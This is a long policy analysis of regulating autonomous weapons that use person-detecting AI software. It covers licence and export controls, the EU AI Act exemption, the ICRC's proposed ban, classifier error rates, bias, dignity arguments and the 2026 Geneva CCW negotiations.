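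To enforce such a ban, the copyright owner has to discover the breach and then sue someone within a court's jurisdiction. Breaches are hard to discover. Even in Ukraine, people have had to examine crashed drones to learn what software Russia uses. Courts in one country also generally cannot judge how another country's army fights, and the threat of a copyright claim will not deter someone planning a murder. CSIS lists Llama among the models that Russian developers adapt for government and military use, despite Meta's policy.

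A licence ban on military use would have more effect on an arms company in a democracy, which has lawyers and could lose its reputation and assets. That might be enough for some developers. Joseph Redmon, for example, was horrified by the US Army's use of his work, not Russia's. But under American law, a copyright owner generally cannot stop the federal government, or a contractor working with its consent, from using a work, and can only claim compensation. A broad ban would also catch uses that few people object to, such as mine clearance and, in some countries, mountain rescue by army helicopter crews.

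### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private companies as well as armies. According to the Act's preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI used in lethal force.

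The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. If an army fine-tunes a public detector for use only in a weapon, the Act does not apply. If a company sells the same detector to an army and a rescue service, the Act still applies to the civilian use. It also applies if a police force borrows a military system for its own work. Software that finds people from the air could therefore face more European paperwork when it is used for rescue than when it is used in a weapon.

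The EU AI Act's exemption for military systems has some justification, because the laws of war still bind armies and member states would have been very unlikely to let the EU set their weapons policy. Criminals cannot benefit from the exemption, but the Act works largely through product rules and fines, which add little to existing laws on murder and explosives.

### Use or computing power

American rules on AI have often used computing power as a measure of danger. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In November 2026 the government announced a rule on foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*). Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this approach is misdirected.

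Small detectors, for example, fall far below the threshold. The second-largest YOLO26 model needs roughly 90 billion operations to process a picture, and about three times as many to train on one. If its developers had shown it a million pictures a hundred times each, training would have taken about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The threshold is nearly four million times higher. Gupta and Reddie give the example of Ukraine, whose army uses Jetsons to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

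They would regulate AI by its intended use and foreseeable effects instead. They define an AI system as weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to help materially with either. A system also counts if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended. They add this second test because intent is hard to prove. A model that would need substantial retraining, such as one that monitors crops, falls outside the definition. Independent evaluators would test systems on particular dangerous tasks, and officials would base export controls on the results.

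The definition works well for some detectors. Gupta and Reddie describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Few civilians need such a detector, so what it can find is good evidence of its purpose.

The capability test works much less well for "person". It excludes the crop model because that model cannot recognise military targets without more training, but a standard YOLO model can already find people. Read strictly, the test could therefore cover nearly every detector in a car or security camera. Gupta and Reddie could reply that drawing a box around someone on a screen harms nobody and that evaluators should look at the whole system. That seems right, but it means the definition would not apply to the detector until somebody built it into a weapon. Their proposed tests have a similar problem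 because they would measure precision and recall on poor images, and rescue researchers are trying to improve the same scores.

Regulation by use is still the better idea, because the use is what matters to the victim. For person detectors, though, this means regulating weapons and the people who use them, and it leaves the model itself almost unregulated. Testing every model before release would be costly for small laboratories and rescue charities. Gupta and Reddie similarly object that large firms can absorb the costs of the present rules more easily, and they accept that central testing could become a bottleneck in their own scheme.

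### Customers, drones and public places

Chip makers could also do more to learn who their customers are. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee published a letter arguing that companies such as Nvidia may need to take extra care where buyers might divert their products, though the letter concerned advanced chips rather than Jetsons. After reports of the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify about how the company monitors where its products go, according to IANS's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026). In Texas, Ukrainians are suing American semiconductor companies over injuries from Russian airstrikes, and a judge was due to hear arguments in May, Fortune (2026) reported. If such claims succeed, chip makers will have a financial reason to supervise their distributors. In TechRadar's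 view, that supervision would help more than further restrictions on the makers.

Such checks suit large orders. A distributor can reasonably ask why a new company with no website wants 5,000 modules, but can hardly investigate every student who buys one. Distributors will probably refuse honest customers in countries known for resale, because refusing is cheaper than checking. A small maker of farm robots in Central Asia could lose its supply.

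Rules on drone sales have the same weakness. DJI, the largest maker of camera drones, suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept using its drones, which they got through resellers and volunteers. Many countries make owners register their drones, which helps police trace careless pilots but not someone who builds a drone from parts. Stricter rules would also delay farmers who survey or spray fields by drone and rescue teams that need a replacement quickly. Authorities can also protect crowded public places directly, whatever software a drone carries.

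## The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people

Controls on chips and licences do little to restrict detectors that anyone can already download, so most proposals focus on the weapon instead. The best known comes from the Red Cross, which wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even if the software is very accurate, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Its main reason is that whether the law protects someone from attack depends on what they are doing, which the box a detector draws around a person does not record.

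### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC began urging governments to agree on limits in 2015. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new, legally binding rules:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people
- limits on all others, covering their targets, how long and how widely they operate, whether civilians are present, and whether a human can supervise them and switch them off.

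Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that the Red Cross announcement was "potentially game-changing" because the organisation had strongly influenced the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. Another expert predicted that the debate would turn to what "unpredictable" means.

The ICRC also proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons. It thinks weapons that use machine learning are likely to be unpredictable, and worries most about software that keeps changing after launch. An ordinary YOLO model doesn't change after launch, but nobody can list in advance which figures it will mark in an unfamiliar street. A strict reading of this ban could cover nearly every weapon that picks targets with a neural network, while a loose one might cover only those that keep learning. The ban on targeting people avoids this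 dispute because it depends on what the weapon attacks, not on how well anyone understands the software.

The ICRC's position has changed little since. In 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called on governments to agree on new rules by 2026. In August 2026 they warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Standard, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*). The ICRC (2026) asked governments to use that November's CCW review conference to launch negotiations. On 18 November it warned that they must act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Spoljaric took a similar message to the UN Security Council six days later (*ICRC president*, 2026).

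The ICRC position paper of March 2026 contains the fullest current version of the proposal. It keeps both bans and describes the second as covering weapons that target humans "directly". It would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to places without civilians.

The word "directly" excludes some weapons that kill people from the ban. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for propane tanks, so the ban would probably not have covered it. The proposed limits on other autonomous weapons would have ruled it out, because a petrol station is not military by nature, the city was full of civilians and no operator could call the drone off. The proposal would not cover most of Ukraine's terminal guidance, because a pilot chooses the target.

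### Why "person" is not a lawful target category

The rule of distinction separates people an army may attack from people it must spare, but an object detector that finds people would detect both. The difference can depend on a person's intentions. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian remains protected if the aim is to sell the weapons for personal gain, but stealing them to help the enemy is direct participation in the fighting, and soldiers may attack the civilian for as long as that participation lasts. A camera might record the same movements in both cases.

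Surrender is also hard to recognize in an image, because the law prescribes no single gesture for it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious, wave incoherently in pain, or crawl towards enemy lines to get help.

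Software that recognises raised hands, like that in South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun, would probably detect the clearest surrenders. It would still miss a gesture that only someone who had watched the previous few minutes would understand.

In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, just as several rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. The commander must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and for as long as it is active, will be lawful. That may be possible if the target is an enemy submarine, which will still be a military objective an hour later, but it is harder if the target is a soldier, whose status can change within seconds.

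The ICRC acknowledges that governments disagree about when an attack begins. But treating the strike as the start of the attack wouldn't help much, because at that point only the software is there to check the targeted person's status.

Depending on how and where an army uses them, the ICRC says, large numbers of such weapons may break another rule, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If a swarm can't recognise surrender or injury, it may go on attacking soldiers who are out of the fight until none are left.

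### Proportionality and precautions

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A detector draws the same box around a soldier alone in a field as around a soldier beside a bus queue, but an attack on the second could kill many civilians. The box also doesn't show whether the soldier is a general or a cook, which affects how much an army would gain from the attack. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon may know neither the expected civilian harm nor the military advantage of any particular strike.

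The rules on precautions require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. The ICRC says that a self-deactivation feature does not by itself satisfy these rules. If another available weapon would let a person step in before the strike, the law may require the army to use that one. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that human decisions during development can't replace control during use, and that autonomous weapons may have to work at human speed. Control during use conflicts with one of the main military reasons for autonomy in Ukraine, which is that a drone that needs no radio link can't be jammed. Without a link, the operator can't call the drone back.

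### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

Suppose developers manage to build a classifier that correctly identifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. An army uses it over a town district with 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters. The classifier marks 19 of the 20 as fighters, but it also wrongly marks 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it marks, 19 are fighters, or 28 per cent.

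The classifier has the same error rate for both groups, but there are 49 times as many civilians for it to be wrong about. If fighters were more common, the same classifier would look far better:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of those marked who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise "95 per cent accuracy" for a weapon even if most of the people it marked would be civilians. The figure would come from tests, perhaps with equal numbers of fighters and civilians, so to interpret it the buyer would need to know how many of the people at the place of use were fighters.

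Raising the confidence threshold would mark fewer civilians but miss more fighters. The classifier might then mark 12 fighters and 5 civilians. About 71 per cent of the people marked would be fighters, but it would miss 8 fighters instead of one, and those fighters might go on to kill soldiers or civilians. To find 19 fighters and have 95 per cent of the people it marks be fighters, the classifier could wrongly mark only one civilian, so it would have to classify 99.9 per cent of civilians correctly.

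The laws of war set no percentage of certainty at which an attack becomes acceptable. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions requires an army to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and a mark that is wrong 72 per cent of the time clearly leaves doubt.

The example probably overstates how well the software would perform. A model trained to find fighters might rely on clothing or equipment. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a harpoon on a fishing boat raises the software's confidence that the boat is military. A shovel could similarly raise a model's confidence that a farmer is a fighter. Error rates can also rise in a new location, as they did in the aerial tests described earlier.

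Repeated checks could put more civilians at risk. If the classifier examined everyone ten times, and each error were independent of the others, it would wrongly mark about 40 per cent of the civilians, or 392 people, at least once. In practice the number would be lower, because the errors would not be independent: the classifier would tend to make the same mistake each time it examined the same farmer with the same shovel. But a weapon that attacked at the first mark would still become more dangerous to civilians the longer it searched.

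A human soldier who was right about 95 per cent of each group would also pick out 49 civilians. Soldiers can sometimes do better by waiting, shouting a warning or asking someone who knows the district. Software could wait too, but it would need new information, and more video of the same farmer may not be enough.

### Uneven errors

In the example, every civilian faces the same risk of a mistake, but real detectors work better on some people than on others. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern of the Georgia Institute of Technology had crowd workers sort pedestrians in American driving pictures into lighter and darker skin tones, then compared how well standard detectors found each group. The detectors were about five percentage points less accurate, on average, for the darker-skinned group. Differences in the time of day or in how much of a person was hidden did not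 explain the gap.

The evidence on age seems stronger. Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on more than 8,000 street pictures, with about 20,000 people labelled by age and 3,500 by skin tone. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, probably in part because children are smaller. The first version of the study also reported a gap of about 7.5 points by skin tone, but the revised version puts much more emphasis on age.

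The best-known evidence on disability is an anecdote. Jutta Treviranus, who studies inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, tested software for self-driving cars with a recording of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. In simulation, the software drove the car into her. After its developers trained it on more examples of wheelchair users, it drove into her with greater confidence, apparently because most of the users in those examples moved forwards. The test involved one person and software that predicts movement, so it gives no error rate for detectors.

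These errors have different consequences in a weapon. A car that fails to detect a child may hit the child, whereas a weapon that searches for people won't aim at a child it fails to detect, but may attack an adult standing beside them because it detected only the adult. The most dangerous bias would be in software that separates fighters from civilians, which might wrongly mark men of a certain age, or people in a certain kind of dress, as fighters more often than others. The pedestrian studies did not measure this bias.

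*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British weapons campaign group Article 36, lists algorithmic bias among the reasons to pay attention to weapons that target people. The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, also call for deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias. Developers can reduce bias with better training images. But equal error rates would not make a weapon lawful, since the classifier in the example above is equally likely to mark any civilian and still marks 49 of them.

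### The objection from dignity

Some people would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Guterres has called it "morally repugnant" for machines to select and kill people without human control and judgement, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The usual explanation is that killing is so serious that a human being should consider the person to be killed and take responsibility for the death. An autonomous weapon attacks whoever matches its target profile, without anyone having considered whether that particular person should die, and its user may never know who was killed.

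L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises the ethical objections to autonomous weapons as the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. Supporters of a ban link these objections to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and the "public conscience" where treaties don't cover a case. It is unclear how much the clause forbids by itself, which is one reason to write a specific rule.

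In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) expects that the people who suffer most from autonomous weapons will be those with the least means to make them or defend themselves against them. Owuamanam writes as a Jesuit and humanitarian worker with experience in the Global South.

One objection to the dignity argument is that war already kills people without anyone considering them individually. A gunner who fires a shell at a trench usually doesn't know who is inside, and it is hard to see why killing them with a shell respects their dignity more than killing them with a drone. Defenders of the ban can answer that the gunner chose that trench at that moment and can explain why. The user of an autonomous weapon chose only a general description of the target and an area. This difference is real but seems to be one of degree, because a gunner shelling a large area at night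 may know very little more than that user.

The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to attack and stays accountable for it. But in its 2021 position, it objected that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with machine processes. These statements are consistent only if deciding to attack is different from deciding whom to attack, and the dignity argument is about deciding whom to attack.

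The dignity objection does not depend on how well the software works. People who give dignity absolute weight would have to reject an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Many people would find that hard to accept, especially if the civilians at risk were their own relatives.

### The argument that machines could spare civilians

Soldiers kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted, angry or confused, and machines don't have these problems. *Warfare* (2026), an entry in a reference work on AI, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who expected robots to do a better job than humans. "They're not afraid," he said in 2005. "They don't forget their orders." The entry also cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent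 person, whereas a machine could record everything it did.

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist mentioned earlier in connection with the SGR-A1, has developed the most careful version of this argument. A soldier who waits to be certain may die, so soldiers often shoot first. Losing a robot doesn't kill a soldier, so an army could program the robot to hold fire until someone shoots at it. If such machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This is the best argument against the Red Cross proposal, and supporters of a ban shouldn't dismiss it by pointing to the faults of today's detectors, which will improve.

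But the argument depends on comparing the error rates of soldiers and software, and most of its evidence is about human failings. Showing that soldiers are bad at telling fighters from civilians doesn't show that software is better. A fair test would give soldiers and software the same scenes, including surrenders, wounded people and farmers with shovels, and count the mistakes. Some of the scenes would have to come from places the developers had never seen.

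The absence of emotion also has a drawback. Soldiers sometimes hold their fire out of pity, or refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. A machine would follow such an order if its software allowed it to. And an army willing to lose robots to protect civilians could instead use them to attack more targets.

Many of the benefits don't require a machine to select anyone. A remotely piloted drone can record its attacks and spare its pilot the fear of being shot. Software could warn a pilot that children seem to be near the target, or stop an attack that a person has ordered. In those roles a false alarm usually means a missed opportunity to attack, so the army can set a low threshold for warning or stopping. Anneken and colleagues, who work for the German defence company Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer research organisation, recommend AI as an assistant and conclude that the human should remain "the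 final and sole decision-maker". Their employers have a commercial interest in selling such assistants, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for a human.

Autonomous weapons still have an advantage where jamming prevents any contact with a pilot. The strongest case for them is probably a place without civilians, such as a trench line that all the residents have fled. Nearly everybody there is a soldier, so the scarcity of soldiers among civilians is no longer a problem. The weapon would still have to recognise soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, and an army would have to be sure that no medic, journalist or returning resident was there.

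### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty point out that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. These laws forbid attacks on civilians and the use of weapons that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and many governments must review new weapons before using them. A general rule can also handle fast-changing technology better than a detailed ban, which may soon be out of date. *Warfare* warns that it is difficult to regulate systems that may look very different in five years.

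The ICRC says that rigorous weapons reviews should already lead to many of the limits it proposes, and that a modification which alters how a weapon works requires a new review. A drone whose developers retrain its target recognition every few weeks would therefore need many reviews. The ICRC still wants a treaty because governments disagree about what existing law requires, and because each government reviews its own weapons. Two honest reviewers could reach different judgements about the same weapon. A ban on targeting people would replace that judgement with a rule that is easier to state.

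A clear rule could also help assign blame. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent, and commanders may argue that they didn't expect the weapon to attack a particular person. *Warfare* suggests that the human who activated the weapon is still a better candidate for blame than the machine, but concedes that this may seem unfair if the weapon behaved unpredictably. Under a ban, using the weapon against people would be unlawful whether or not it hit the right ones.

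### Whether anyone would obey

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, and some of those may cheat, so a country that gave up autonomous weapons could face an enemy that kept them. The ICRC admits that a similar problem has hampered the effort to eliminate landmines, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their opponents do. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the mine ban treaty.

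The number of mine victims has fallen greatly since governments adopted the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, although several of the largest powers never joined. A ban can reduce production and exports, and make a weapon embarrassing to use, even if it doesn't stop everyone. The proposed ban would do little to stop someone from committing murder with a hobby drone, but murder is already illegal, and those laws are worth keeping even though some people break them.

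The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed to before armies had used them in battle. That ban still let armies develop lasers for use against equipment. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would likewise let countries build ones that shoot down missiles or drones, which would make it easier for them to join.

The comparison is less encouraging in other respects, because blinding lasers were never very important to any army, and a hobbyist could not assemble one from free software and a camera drone. By the time the ICRC made its recommendation in 2021, Turkey's STM had also advertised that the Kargu-2's software helped it attack people. On 3 December 2026 the ICRC's law and policy blog published the organisation's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a call to "revisit" a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous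 weapons. The word "revisit" suggests that the idea had lost ground in the negotiations.

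## The November 2026 decision in Geneva and the national rules

In Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to spend two more years drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, and put off deciding whether those rules will be binding. The Red Cross had wanted them to start negotiating a treaty instead. For now, an army that builds a weapon around free software for detecting people has to follow the general laws of war and whatever policy its own government has adopted.

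### How the draft came about

The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the members held three informal meetings and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Any member can take part in the group, which agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019.

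In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft called the rolling text and revised it over the next two and a half years. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 did a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the 128.

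The UN General Assembly took up the subject in parallel. It votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. The second passed a year later by 166 to 3 and led to consultations in New York in May 2025. Later in 2025 the United States, which had voted for the first resolution, joined Russia in voting against a new one.

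The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after some late cuts. The day before, In den Bosch had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. The explanation, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, was that some governments rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties they already had. Armenia regretted that the new version did not cover transfers, which matter a great deal if cheap weapons spread mainly through sales. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report left out some of the progress made but was still a good enough basis for negotiations.

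### What the conference decided

Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Austria, Belgium and Ireland were the strongest supporters of a binding treaty and wanted to negotiate it within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

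The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, Jurist reports. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said they saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

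The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal fails if one member objects. Delegates negotiated through the night until shortly before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, but did not overcome Russia's objections. The conference then adopted a weaker mandate, which asks countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

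Bot Mutiny called the outcome a collapse, while the Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, called it a "significant step forward". The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group may now write the instrument instead of a list of elements for it. But any government that could block a treaty in 2026 will still be able to block one in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Unless Russia and the United States change their positions, the most likely results are a text mild enough for both to accept or no text at all.

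### What the draft would cover

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets this definition if a human set the target's parameters. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that people always do some of the identifying before launch, by choosing the category of target, building its profile and setting the confidence required for a match. In a weapon that uses YOLO, the category would be "person", the profile would be the trained model and the required confidence would be the detector's threshold.

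Negotiators later changed some of the wording. Shortly before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a class, but the case is different when people have identified a particular formation. The definition would therefore cover a drone that attacks anyone it detects in a street, wherever its software came from. It would probably also cover the Altius, an American drone that can find targets by itself but normally waits for an operator's decision.

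Most of the draft's prohibitions repeat existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. The most useful one for regulating person detectors forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Detectors can produce two or three times as many false alarms in a new place, so an army that had not tested its weapon in similar surroundings would struggle to show that it could anticipate the effects. The clause would not ban the weapon entirely, because the army might be able to show this for an evacuated trench line.

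The clause on human control is much weaker than it sounds. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and by September the chair had changed the order to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that a human must control the weapon throughout its operation (United Nations, 2026). Singapore objected to any such requirement, since an air defence system may have only seconds to react. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Even the ICRC told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly. A commander who launched a person-seeking drone that had no radio could therefore claim to have exercised control by setting its search area and flight time. The truth of that claim would depend on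 how well the commander knew who was in the area.

Limits on time and area would help because the weapon would usually pass fewer civilians. The December draft recommends limiting how long and how widely an autonomous weapon operates and how many attacks it makes, but it gives no figures, so the limit could be an hour above a trench or a week above a city. The version under discussion in September no longer mentioned the number of attacks, although the ICRC and several governments wanted it back. Another clause is meant to stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning during flight. An ordinary YOLO model would satisfy this clause because it doesn't learn after launch.

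Only the clause on target types came close to treating people separately. The December version recommended that governments "restrict their use to military objects". Read literally, "objects" excludes people, but this was only a recommendation and governments could have read it differently. The restriction was gone by July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for targets to be limited to things that are military by nature. That would include a tank but exclude a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning, which may be full of commuters by the afternoon.

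The same paper proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people, as a detector's "person" category does. The changes In den Bosch announced on 3 September did not include this ban. Without it, the same rules would apply to a weapon that searches for soldiers as to one that searches for tanks. The draft also applies only to armed conflict, so it would do little about police use or about someone who builds such a weapon at home.

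### American, British and Chinese policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapons that search for people either, but it makes them harder to approve. Three officials must agree before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

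Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. These requirements are more specific than those in the Geneva draft, and an American unit would have to meet them even with a detector it downloaded for free.

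Semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator selects the targets, don't need the senior review. Some supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that protect a ship from missiles, are also exempt, but only when they target equipment. In this one respect, American policy treats people as a separate kind of target.

Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and, until 2029, to report every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The defence act for the 2026 budget year also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, which could change the review itself.

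British policy, set out in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so a drone that seeks out people might be allowed if its operators had restricted it tightly enough. Like the American directive, the policy leaves most of the decision to the officials who judge each weapon.

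China told the CCW in 2022 that it favoured banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The features it listed include having no human control at any stage, being impossible to stop, killing indiscriminately and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be unacceptable, almost nothing would qualify. A drone with an ordinary detector could attack civilians by mistake and still fall outside the ban because its software doesn't change after launch.

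### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires governments that have joined the protocol to review new weapons they study, develop or buy, and determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but has carried out its own reviews since the 1970s. Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 was developed, has not joined either, and told the expert group that the draft's language on reviews could not add to its obligations.

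A reviewer would first check whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, and none bans person-seeking drones outright. The reviewer would then ask whether soldiers using the drone as intended can direct it at lawful targets and limit its effects. The reviewer might conclude that they can in an area without civilians, and approve the drone only for use in such areas. The reviewer's government does not have to publish the conclusion, so outsiders may never learn about this condition or whether soldiers followed it.

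Software is harder to review because it is so easy to change. In the earlier example of the town district, lowering the threshold raised the number of civilians marked from 5 to 49, so a review that approved the model without specifying a threshold would have done very little to limit that number. Retraining the model can matter as much as changing the threshold.

The December draft calls for another review after changes that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", because an army could use the word to avoid reviews. But reviewing every small correction would be unworkable in a war, and might discourage developers from fixing faults. A better draft would probably keep the word and specify that retraining a model or lowering its threshold always counts as significant.

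### Inside the CCW or outside it

Supporters of a treaty can negotiate one without Russia. In May 1996 the CCW's members restricted anti-personnel mines but could not agree to ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 signed it in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008.

The case for staying in the CCW is that its members include Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel, all of which have advanced weapons industries. If these countries would ignore a strict rule, a modest one that they follow might protect more people. The CCW also brings military and technical experts into the talks, a point the United Kingdom emphasised in September. Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive" and might stop cooperating in the CCW if a rival process began.

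The case for leaving the CCW is mostly that it moves slowly and that a separate treaty could cover more. The CCW has added only one protocol since 1996, a 2003 agreement on clearing explosives left behind by wars. Governments negotiating outside it could adopt the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people without weakening it to satisfy opponents, and could include police use, which the laws of war don't cover. They could also forbid members to sell such weapons or help anyone else make them, which might slow the trade in ready-made drones even if the countries with the largest armies did not join.

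The ban on landmines is an encouraging precedent only up to a point. By the 1990s many generals thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas both sides in Ukraine are investing in autonomy because they consider it essential. When a weapon matters more to the states that own it, they may refuse to join a ban. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which supporters negotiated through the General Assembly.

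Governments could continue talks in the CCW until 2028 and prepare a treaty outside it in the meantime. Opponents might be more willing to compromise if they could be left out, although that prospect did not persuade them in 1996. If the expert group produces only a voluntary text, or nothing, the argument for waiting will be much weaker.

### Checking compliance

Neither the CCW nor the December draft provides for inspectors. The draft expects each state to investigate and report incidents through its own procedures. The mine ban treaty also has no permanent inspectors and relies largely on annual reports, but stockpiled mines are easier to identify than autonomous drones, which can look just like piloted ones.

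Defining autonomous weapons by their capabilities would make inspection easier, because inspectors would have to show only that a drone could select targets by itself, not that it did so in a particular attack. But a software update can add that ability to many drones that already carry a camera and a computer. If the definition covered every drone that could run such software, it would include a large share of the world's drones. If it covered only drones with the software installed, each inspection would be valid only until the next update.

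Even a complete copy of a drone's software could be hard to interpret. Finding "person" in its list of categories would not prove that the drone was programmed to attack people, because one that calls off attacks when people are nearby needs the same category. Inspectors would have to examine what the rest of the program does after a person is detected. Few armies would let them, and Türkiye put on record that nothing in the group's report should require governments to share source code or training data.

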